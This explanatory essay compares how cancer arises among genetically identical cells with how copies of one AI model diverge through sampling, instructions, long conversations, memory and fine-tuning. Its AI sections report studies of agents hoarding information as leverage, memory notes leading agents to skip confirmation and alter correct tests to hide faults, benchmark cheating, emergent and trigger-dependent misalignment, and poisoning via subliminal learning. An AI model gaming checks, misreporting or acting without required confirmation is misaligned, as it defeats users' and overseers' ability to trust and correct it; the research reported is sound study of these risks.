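| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly at everything. But o3 could do the work very well when it had the information it needed, so its main problem was that its copies did not share enough with one another. About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market and agents lost nothing by sharing.

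The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its agents received truthful answers to 95% of the requests they made themselves, yet output fell by two thirds when software made the requests instead. Yadav and colleagues count this as a failure to cooperate, but the agents might have been unable to keep up with so many automatic requests.

The result for o3 is a serious problem for the argument that copies can trust each other because they share goals. These agents had the same weights and the same instruction, which stated the goal without "I" or "my". Most likely, the agents did not fully adopt the goal they were given. They could see how much revenue each agent had earned, and some may have treated the task as a contest. Hiding this information, along with other public messages and the agents' own earlier notes, raised o3's output by 22% and o3-mini's by 29%. It lowered Claude Sonnet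 4's output by 15%, perhaps because its agents had been using the information to coordinate.

When the researchers gave agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. Agents that cared only about the group's total would have shared everything without the bonus.

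## How does cancer arise among cells with the same genome?

Cancer arises when some of a body's cells acquire changes that they pass on to their descendants, and those descendants multiply at the expense of other cells. Healthy cells cooperate far more reliably than the copies of o3 that withheld information from one another. But a body's cells have to cooperate for decades, and they don't stay identical for that long.

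### One genome, many copying errors

A human body grows from one fertilised egg into about 37 trillion cells, according to *Quantitative Aspects of the Human Cell Proteome*. About 90% of these, mostly red blood cells and platelets, have no nucleus and can't divide. The rest carry the egg's genome of about six billion DNA letters, counting the sets from both parents. A dividing cell copies all of them and occasionally gets one wrong. Sunlight and spontaneous chemical reactions also change letters between divisions, and the cell's repair machinery misses some of the damage. Cells therefore steadily acquire changes to their DNA, called somatic mutations.

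Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, counted mutations in crypts, tiny pits in the gut lining. All the cells in a crypt descend from one recent stem cell, a long-lived cell that keeps dividing to replace others, so the mutations they share were already in that stem cell. In people, these cells gained about 47 single-letter changes a year. At that rate, a 60-year-old's gut cells would each carry about 2,800, or one in every two million letters of DNA.

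Other tissues have similar rates. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, took mouth swabs from 1,042 people and estimated 18 to 23 single-letter changes per cell per year. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Molecular Continuity in Pathogenesis of Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, a review, reports about 40 mutations per cell per year in the oesophagus. Mouse gut cells gain 796 changes a year, but mice live much shorter lives. Among the 16 mammal species that Cagan and colleagues studied, the number of mutations per cell at the end of life differed only about threefold, although lifespans differed about thirtyfold. Natural selection may therefore limit how different a body's cells become.

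### Selection inside the body

Most mutations do not change how a cell behaves. A driver mutation helps a cell's descendants outnumber their neighbours, for example by making them divide more often or survive when they would normally die. In the oesophagus, cells constantly fall away from the surface, and dividing cells underneath replace them. If each dividing cell leaves one dividing descendant on average, its lineage stays the same size.

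Suppose a mutation raises that average by 1%, to 1.01. After 1,000 divisions, the lineage would contain an average of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, dividing cells. This would take about 30 years at 33 divisions a year, the estimate for stem cells in the human oesophagus that Nunney (2022) uses in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*. Real clones grow more slowly once most mutant cells have other mutants as neighbours, and many die out by chance.

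*What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* summarises the long-standing multistage model, in which cancer develops only after one stem cell lineage has collected several driver mutations. As cells carrying the first driver mutation multiply, the second becomes more likely to occur in one of them. With 21,000 such cells instead of one, it is about 21,000 times as likely.

Early steps of this kind are common in healthy people. Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, sequenced eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people, and Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, did the same with the oesophagus of nine organ donors. All the tissue looked normal. The table combines their estimates with those from the mouth swabs:

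| Normal tissue | People | Cells with cancer-linked mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-exposed eyelid skin | Aged 55 to 73 | 18–32% |
| Lining of the oesophagus | Middle-aged and older | 12–80% in the gene *NOTCH1*, 2–37% in *TP53* |
| Lining of the mouth | Older participants | 10–20% |

To test whether selection had spread these mutations, the researchers compared mutations that alter a protein with silent ones, which leave it unchanged. Without selection, each kind should appear in proportion to how often it arises. In the oesophagus, across 74 cancer-linked genes, mutations that replaced one building block of a protein with another were 2.2 times as common as expected, so selection accounts for about (2.2 − 1)/2.2 of them, or 55%. Mutations that cut a protein short were 8.6 times as common as expected, so selection accounts for about 88% of those.

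Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, used a computer model of skin to argue that many large clones may be large only because they started early in life. But silent mutations can arise early too, so an early start doesn't explain why protein-altering mutations are so much more common.

A mutation that spreads well through normal tissue doesn't necessarily lead to cancer. *NOTCH1* mutations occupied 30% to 80% of the oesophagus in most of the middle-aged and older donors, but they occur in only about 10% of cancers of the same cell type. Abby, Dentro and colleagues (2023) found in *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* that these mutations help cells take over normal tissue but impair tumour growth. *TP53* mutations, by contrast, occur in a minority of normal cells but in more than 90% of the cancers. Cells that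 displace their neighbours may therefore do the body little harm, as long as they still perform the tissue's normal functions.

### What cancer cells stop doing

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as the breakdown of five kinds of cooperation that a body depends on:

| Cooperation in a healthy body | What cancer cells do |
|---|---|
| Cells divide only when the body needs more of them | Keep dividing |
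| Damaged or unneeded cells die | Survive |
| Cells specialise in different jobs | Stay immature or lose their specialised form |
| Cells share food and oxygen | Draw new blood vessels towards themselves and use up more than their share |
| Cells maintain the material around them and clear away waste | Break down that material and invade nearby tissue |

They call these failures cheating, which they define as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cheater an advantage in survival or reproduction. This is defection in the sense of the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the cell's lineage gains less than the body loses. Cheating doesn't require a plan, since a cell can keep dividing just because its controls on division have failed.

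Aktipis and colleagues looked for the same failures in other animals, plants, fungi and algae. They found disorganised or immature cells in every group with cancer-like growths, but they found reports of cells taking resources or damaging their surroundings only for animals and plants. Biologists have studied the other groups much less, so this difference may not be real.

One kind of cheating can promote another. A crowded tumour runs short of food and fills with waste, which gives an advantage to cells that can move away. Those cells may then invade other tissues, where selection again favours the cells that take the most resources. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that this feedback may partly explain how a local growth becomes a cancer that spreads through the body.

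### Why cancer is compatible with kin selection

Cancer is consistent with kin selection, even though it sets cells against what seem to be their own clones. A mutant cell is no longer related to its neighbours at the gene that changed, so Hamilton's rule predicts that it will spread.

The mutant cell's descendants share the changed gene, so by the same theory they could cooperate with one another. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that cells in advanced cancers may begin to cooperate again, for instance by releasing growth factors that benefit the whole colony. The evidence is still limited, but if this is right, some cancers are groups of closely related cells that cooperate against the body they came from.

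Cancer is therefore evidence against the narrower claim that cells that start out identical will stay identical in the ways that matter for cooperation. They may diverge if they can change, pass the change on and benefit from it. Cancer doesn't show whether copies of an AI model meet these conditions.

### Tumours without driver mutations

Cells can also diverge while their genes stay the same. A neuron and a skin cell have nearly the same DNA but use different parts of it. Cells can keep their pattern of active genes for as long as they live, or pass it on when they divide. Polycomb proteins help maintain these patterns by keeping certain genes switched off.

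Parreno, Loubiere and colleagues (2024), in *Transient loss of Polycomb components induces an epigenetic cancer fate*, tested what happens when this control fails briefly. They engineered fruit fly larvae whose developing eye tissue stopped making a Polycomb protein called PH at 29 °C and made it again at 18 °C. The protein was gone after 24 hours at 29 °C and back within 48 hours of cooling. Every treated eye tissue still became a tumour, and the tumours kept growing after the protein returned. When the researchers transplanted pieces of the tumours into healthy adult flies, the tumours survived more than ten rounds of transplantation and spread to distant organs.

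The researchers sequenced 12 tumour samples and four normal ones to look for driver mutations. Seven of the tumour samples had fewer mutations than at least one normal sample, and no gene had damaging mutations in all 12. About 93% of the mutations were too rare within their samples to have driven the growth of a whole tissue.

A loop of gene activity seems to have sustained the tumours. While PH was missing, genes for a growth signal switched on, and the signal activated another gene, *zfh1*, which stops cells from maturing. Most of the affected genes returned to normal when PH was restored, but several in this loop stayed on. When the researchers suppressed PH together with either *zfh1* or a key protein in the signal's pathway, the tumours grew much less and some of the cells matured.

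These cells stopped cooperating even though they had the same genes. No mutation caused the change, which makes this a harder case for anyone who trusts a shared genome to ensure cooperation. It doesn't contradict Hamilton's rule, which concerns the genes that selection favours over generations. Selection had shaped the flies' genome for bodies in which PH is present, and the experiment removed PH. But the result shows that shared genes produce cooperation only while the controls that switch them on and off are working.

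The fly tumours also began differently from the clones in human skin. Within a day, cells throughout the tissue were copying their DNA abnormally, so most or all of them had probably switched together, without a rare cell first having to outcompete its neighbours. For AI copies, a mutation is most like fine-tuning, while a change in cell state is more like a difference in context or memory.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. *A tumor-suppressive role of the PRC1 Polycomb epigenetic complex* reports that losing another Polycomb component for 24 or 48 hours also caused tumours in the gut of adult flies. Some childhood brain tumours, called posterior fossa ependymomas, have few mutations and may start in a similar way. But the review *Evidence of Epigenetic Oncogenesis* notes that, in mice, the first stages of cancer without cancer-causing mutations are still very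 hard to observe. Epigenetic changes may also lead to genetic ones, since *Sustained inactivation of the Polycomb PRC1 complex induces DNA repair defects* found that a longer loss of Polycomb control makes the genome unstable.

Restoring the missing protein did not cure the flies. A commentary, *Cancer can be a purely epigenetic disorder*, suggests that the protein may have come back too late, after immature cells had already begun to develop abnormally.

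### How bodies limit defection

Some of the body's defences act between generations. Most animals begin life as one cell, and this single-cell bottleneck removes the differences that had built up among the parent's cells. Suppose 1% of a parent's cells carry a selfish mutation. If each offspring grew from 100 of the parent's cells, picked at random, about 63% of offspring would start with at least one mutant. If each grows from one cell, 99% start with none. The other 1% consist entirely of mutants, which have no cooperative neighbours to exploit, so a mutation that harms the body harms its own carriers.

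The bottleneck works only at the start of life, and Lawson and colleagues note that a newborn's blood cells already carry 60 to 80 somatic mutations each. The bottleneck is also not strictly necessary for cooperation, since Aktipis and colleagues point out that bacteria from different lineages can form large, organised groups. But these groups have trouble with cheats. Colonies of the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* usually form from several genotypes, some of which avoid their share of the work.

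Animals also set aside the germ line, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutation in the skin or gut can't reach the next generation, however well it spreads through the body. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* argues that germ cells probably maintain their DNA much better than body cells, which only have to last one lifetime. The separation is only a partial defence, because germ cells can compete among themselves. Slaughter (2026), in *Article Watch*, lists a study by Neville and colleagues that found extensive positive selection in the male germ line.

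A cell that detects damage to its DNA can stop dividing or kill itself. The protein p53, encoded by the gene *TP53*, is central to both responses. The damaged cell must carry out this defence itself, and a mutation can disable it. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* reports that *TP53* is mutated in more than half of all cancers.

The layout of a tissue can keep surviving mutant cells from spreading. The gut lining consists of many separate crypts, each with a few stem cells, and a mutant that takes over one crypt may have trouble getting into the next. This may help explain why cancer-driving mutations are uncommon in human gut crypts, even though gut cells gain mutations faster than cells in the mouth.

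The immune system can also find and destroy abnormal cells. Indirect evidence for this comes from *HLA-A* and *B2M*, genes that cells use to display fragments of their proteins to immune cells. Mutations in these genes are common in head and neck cancers, but Lawson and colleagues found little or no sign that selection favours such mutations in the normal lining of the mouth. Evading the immune system therefore seems to become an advantage only later, when the cells are abnormal enough to provoke an immune response. The inflammation caused by that response may also help tumours grow.

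### The elephant's extra genes

If every cell has some chance of starting a cancer, large animals that live a long time should get far more of it. Nunney calculates the risk with a formula for the multistage model, which holds when the risk is small:

p = C(ukT)ᴹ

Here C is the number of stem cells at risk, u is the mutation rate per division, k is the number of divisions a year, T is the number of years and M is the number of driver mutations needed. The term ukT is roughly the chance that a stem cell lineage has acquired one particular driver mutation. Raising it to the power M gives the chance that the lineage has acquired all M.

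Nunney compares elephants with the rock hyrax, a relative that weighs about 3 kg and may resemble their common ancestor. An African elephant weighs about 1,340 times as much and can reproduce until about age 65, compared with 11 for the hyrax. If colorectal cancer requires four driver mutations, an elephant with a hyrax's defences would have about 1.6 million times the hyrax's risk (1,340 × (65/11)⁴). Even if the hyrax's risk were only 0.1%, the elephant would be almost certain to get the cancer.

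Elephants could offset this by cutting their mutation rate 36-fold or by evolving cells that need more mutations to become cancerous. In this example, ukT for an elephant is about 0.019, so each extra mutation required cuts the risk about 53-fold, and four extra mutations would be more than enough. Disabling both copies of a tumour suppressor gene takes two mutations, so about two more of these genes would be enough. Adding a few independent safeguards may therefore be easier than making DNA copying much more accurate.

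Elephants appear to have done something similar. They have 20 copies of *TP53*, and *TP53 copy number expansion* links the increase to the evolution of their large bodies and to cells that kill themselves readily after DNA damage. A mutant probably doesn't have to disable all 20 copies, because Nunney found that 14 of the 19 extra copies in African elephants can encode at most 88 of the normal protein's 390 amino acids, and that they seem to have spread by chance rather than selection. One or a few of the extra copies may still help, since *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* identified one that can trigger cell death. Elephant cells may also have other protections. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* found that they are good at pausing to repair their DNA.

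Elephants get much less cancer than their size would suggest. *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* cites an estimate that 96% of them would develop it if their defences were only as good as ours. In records of 644 captive elephants, cancer mortality was about 5%, compared with up to 25% in humans, according to *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma*.

Peto's paradox is the weak link between cancer and body size across species. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) reject it in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* because larger species had more cancer in their sample of 263 species. They estimate that an Asian elephant has about as much cancer as they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's point was about scale. Humans have about 1,000 times as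 many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, but they don't have thousands of times as much cancer. The two groups largely agree that larger animals have evolved better defences against cancer, but that these don't quite make up for their size.

### How rare cancer is per cell

In the United States, 39 in 100 people will develop cancer during their lives, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Together, those 100 people have about 370 trillion cells with a nucleus at any one time. If each cancer starts from one cell, there is about one cancer for every 9.5 trillion cells.

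This figure overstates how trustworthy cells are, because most are too short-lived or too specialised to start a cancer. A stricter comparison counts only stem cells. Nunney uses an estimate of 200 million stem cells in the tissue where colorectal cancer starts. Even if all 39 cancers had begun there, that would be only one cancer for every 500 million stem cells.

Lesser forms of defection are much more common, as the mutant clones in normal skin and oesophagus show. Cells often outcompete their neighbours, but very few get past all the body's defences. One lineage that does can be enough to kill. The American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that cancer kills 1 in 9 men and 1 in 13 women worldwide.

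The body's defences against cancer also work best at the ages when people have and raise children. In the United States, 88% of people diagnosed with cancer are at least 50, and selection does little to improve protection after the years of reproduction and child-rearing. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that these defences use energy and compete with other vital functions, so a body that suppressed every possible defector might do worse overall than one that allowed some risk.

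## How do copies of one model come to behave differently?

Copies of a model begin to diverge as soon as they run. Chance, instructions, long conversations, stored notes and fine-tuning can all make them differ. Unlike a body, which can't reset a cell, an operator can restart a copy with an empty context and its original instructions. How much this helps depends on where the difference lies:

| Source of divergence | What changes | How long it lasts | Does a restart undo it? |
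|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Which tokens the software picks | Until the session ends | Yes, but the new session will vary too |
| Instructions | The copy's task, role or client | While they are in the context, and sometimes longer | Only if the new copy gets different instructions |
| Long conversation | The text the copy responds to | Until the session ends | Yes |
| Stored memory | The notes that software loads into each session | Until someone edits or deletes them | No, unless the operator also clears the memory |
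| Fine-tuning | The weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | No |

Copies can behave differently while pursuing the same goal. One purchasing copy may order parts by email and another through a website, while both look for the lowest price. If a stored note makes one of them choose fast delivery over a low price in every order, its goal has changed, because its choices consistently favour a different outcome. Even then, the two copies have a conflict of interest only if one copy's success can make the other do worse, for instance because they share a budget.

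### Random sampling

Small amounts of randomness in choosing tokens quickly make copies diverge. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 99%, two identical copies will both pick it about 98% of the time, and the chance that they both pick it 100 times in a row is only about 13%. After the first mismatch, their contexts differ, so the model calculates different probabilities for everything that follows.

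Even if the software always chooses the most likely token, some variation remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it to rounding. A computer that keeps three digits turns 1,230 + 23.4 into 1,250, so the order in which it adds a long list of numbers can affect the total. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. A copy's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time. According to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines researchers sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

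Rounding matters most when the model has no clear favourite for the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. A coding copy that is almost certain to hold back on the shared test server will probably do so every time, but one that is nearly undecided might not. In models that reason at length before answering, tiny differences in the first few tokens can grow into different chains of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

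These changes affect only how the copies behave. Neither copy consistently favours a different outcome from the other, and they might swap answers if the operator ran both again.

### Instructions and roles

Instructions can divide copies much more sharply, as when two agents with the same weights haggled for different clients, or when one line of context reversed GPT-4o's loyalties. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied what such instructions change inside a model. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. The researchers call this dimension the assistant axis, and a model's position on it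 shows how assistant-like its current persona is.

The roles affected how often the models gave harmful answers, as well as their style. The models gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions when asked directly, and to 65% to 89% when first told to play characters likely to comply. A role far from the assistant isn't necessarily malicious, though. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

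An instruction can keep influencing an agent after it has been replaced. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents traded stocks in a simulation where they could pursue high profits or low emissions but not both. After the agents had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions and left the rest of the context alone. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit for the remaining ten steps, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting also switched well.

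If a company changed its instructions during the day, some copies already at work might keep following the old ones, while copies started afterwards would follow the new ones. Because the old and new instructions favour opposite outcomes, these copies would have different goals, and two that managed the same portfolio would undo each other's trades. Restarting the older copy would solve the problem because its goal of making a profit exists only in its context.

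### Long conversations

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models leave their usual persona when nobody tells them to. Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one simulated conversation, Qwen promised a lonely user that it would be with them forever and didn't encourage them to talk to anyone else.

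The models mostly reacted to what the user had just written, rather than sliding gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. Practical questions could also bring a model back to its normal range. A series of requests for ordinary explanations did this after the researchers had made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and Qwen then refused a harmful request in half of the reruns.

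In the company with a thousand copies, the support copies that deal with distressed customers would probably diverge more than the coding copies. The experiment shows that a model's persona, and therefore its behaviour, can change, but it doesn't show what outcomes a drifted model would pursue. The three models tested were not among the most capable, and they did not reason before answering.

A persona an operator chooses may be no more stable. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu (2026) tested four models as AI companions, using 27 personas in 2,008 synthetic conversations. No model kept its persona reliably, and none of the three memory settings consistently solved the problem. The models averaged 44.4% on questions about how the conversations had developed and did little better than guessing on questions about the user's state.

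Opinions can shift as well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that raised safety concerns, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. In a separate test, the models answered political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures. The researchers also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a view, much as booking a vegan restaurant might. The table shows how often the models' positions changed:

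| Model | Stated view after debate | Action after debate | Stated view after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Chance probably explains little of the effect of reading, since GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated political views when it did its own web research instead. Two copies of GPT-5 that had debated different opponents might therefore give opposite advice on the same dilemma. The changed actions are closer to a change of goals than the changed opinions are, but one choice per topic doesn't show that a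 copy would consistently pursue the new outcome.

Newer agents seem better at sticking to an explicit goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested over long contexts. Menon and colleagues repeated its stock-trading test with newer models and sent them news and messages that favoured lower emissions over profit. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps.

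The newer models did worse when they took over another agent's work. The researchers gave them the 30-step history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted from its goal and asked them to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the right one every time. An operator who forks a copy or gives its transcript to a replacement may therefore pass on its drift.

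It is not always clear in these tests that the goal has changed. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but a copy that has the right goal and pursues it badly could equally behave this way.

### Stored memory

Memory carries a copy's differences into later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes from harmless work could cause trouble later. In one experiment, agents did small coding chores such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers loaded the note into a fresh session in which the agent could make a serious mistake, such as sending a $1.2 million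 payment run to an unverified account.

They compared these sessions with others in which the same model had no memory, so the weights and the task were identical. The table gives some of the largest effects, along with one model that hardly changed:

| What the earlier session involved | Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With its own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tired of confirming small chores | Acting without a necessary check | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
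| The same | The same | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |
| A user asking for kindness after bad news | Preferring the user's weaker poem | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| A user hurt by feedback that missed errors | Finding flaws in sound arguments | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Repairing outdated software tests | Cheating on a coding benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| The same | The same | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

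Much of the damage happened when the agents wrote their notes. A user's "no need to check with me" during a clean-up became a general rule against asking for confirmation. A model that judged 599 of these notes rated 93% of them broader than what the user had said. In the experiment with software tests, the agents first updated tests that were out of date and later encountered correct tests that had caught broken security features. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct tests to hide the fault 82% of the time, compared with 3% with no memory and under 1% with the full transcript of the earlier work.

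Keeping the transcript instead of a note does not fully solve the problem, though. In the experiment about skipping confirmation, transcripts alone led Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to act unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases.

Most of these results show a change in behaviour, in which a copy applies a habit in the wrong place, but the notes about speed come closer to a change of goals. When a user said "you should prioritize speed here", 77% to 99% of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting goal, depending on the model, and only 32 of 575 notes limited it to that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then went ahead more than half of the time on high-stakes tasks where it should have asked the user first. It would have carried this goal into every later session, although nobody had meant to give it a new one.

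Liang and colleagues tested mainly Claude models, in scenarios they designed to reveal such failures. But Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in all eight models they tested. Notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift, led agents to choose worse tool settings in tasks where the trait was irrelevant. The rate of degraded settings was 38% to 83% with these notes and 5% to 12% with neutral ones.

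Two of a company's AI reviewers could have the same weights and still reach opposite verdicts on the same report, because one has notes about an upset user and the other has notes about an angry one. This difference would persist through restarts until someone edited the notes. Copies that all read from one shared memory would not diverge in this way, but a single bad note could mislead them all.

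### Fine-tuning on bad examples

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far beyond that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant put security flaws in its code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

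The model gave misaligned answers to eight test questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Two controls help explain why the models became misaligned. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not, so training on code in general was not the cause. The other control used examples of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these models wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones, but without the broader misbehaviour. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough, and it seems to matter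 whether the examples show an assistant harming its user or doing what the user wants.

Training on insecure code does not always make a model misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, and only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end a friendship if someone betrayed its trust. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, found reduced alignment in all four models it tested, including Qwen3-235B and an even larger Qwen model. Misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early, when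 the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding skill.

The misbehaviour covers so many subjects that a change of goals is a more plausible explanation than a single bad habit. But most of the evidence still comes from models' written answers to questions, and those answers have no consequences.

### Faults that appear only in some copies

Fine-tuning can also leave a fault that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when instructed to format its answers as Python code. A model trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations could also still give misaligned answers when given coding cues.

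In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and had poisonous ingredients, while the rest were safe and had no fish. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. If the company's thousand agents were copies of a model with such a fault, they would all have identical weights, but only those whose work resembled the bad examples would be likely to misbehave, so a check of the others could miss the problem.

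Adding more harmless data can strengthen a fault in a model, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of ordinary questions from users called Michael in German and answered everyone else in English.

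The researchers offer a simple explanation. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the number task, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name Michael. All 5,000 original examples involve both, so they require only that:

a + b = 1

Training tends to meet this requirement mainly through *a*. The added examples contain the number task without any German, so they push *a* to 0, and *b* rises to 1 instead. When Michael asks for a short story, there is no number task, so only *b* matters. Neither longer training on the original lists nor removing Michael's name from them produced the effect.

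Misbehaviour followed the same pattern. Clarke and colleagues paired examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for a task with instructions to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to general questions about as often as the original model. When these examples made up 20% of the training data and the rest was harmless, the rate rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the instructions about the grading script were in the model's context. The German answers are plainly a change in behaviour, while the misaligned ones could reflect a change of goals. That change would last only as long as the instructions stayed in the context, so a copy might have it in one session and lose it in the next.

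### How a shared origin spreads a fault

Michael's lists contained no German but taught a model German through subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction, yet it often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

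The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned student models on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all their weights freely, students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time. The figure was 87% with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that limits how training can change the weights. Feng and colleagues argue that the effect is not peculiar to LoRA, because other restrictions on training also strengthened it, as did adding more lists.

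Cloud and colleagues concluded that a preference transfers only if the teacher and student start from the same base model. Later researchers have found some transfer between different models, but it is weak when the data is only numbers. It is stronger when the teacher writes ordinary answers, perhaps because even careful filtering leaves traces of the preference that any model could learn from.

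One explanation Feng and colleagues discuss is that a model's weights tie unrelated tokens together, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of, say, "087". A teacher that loves owls will then write "087" slightly more often. When training makes the student more likely to write "087", the same tie raises the probability of "owl". A different model has different ties, so training on the same lists would change it in some other way. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but any explanation has to account for why the effect is strongest between models that started out the same.

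A shared origin can help a fault spread. Suppose a company regularly fine-tunes its model on the best reports its copies have written. A bad note in one department's shared memory gives its copies a fault, and the company filters out every report in which the fault is visible. Training on the remaining reports could still move the fault into the weights, and every copy started afterwards would have it. Reports from an unrelated model would be less likely to transfer the fault. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues saw misalignment spread through training data in this way. A company that trains on its copies' output has no barrier like the one between an animal's body cells and its germ line, which keeps most changes acquired during life from being inherited.

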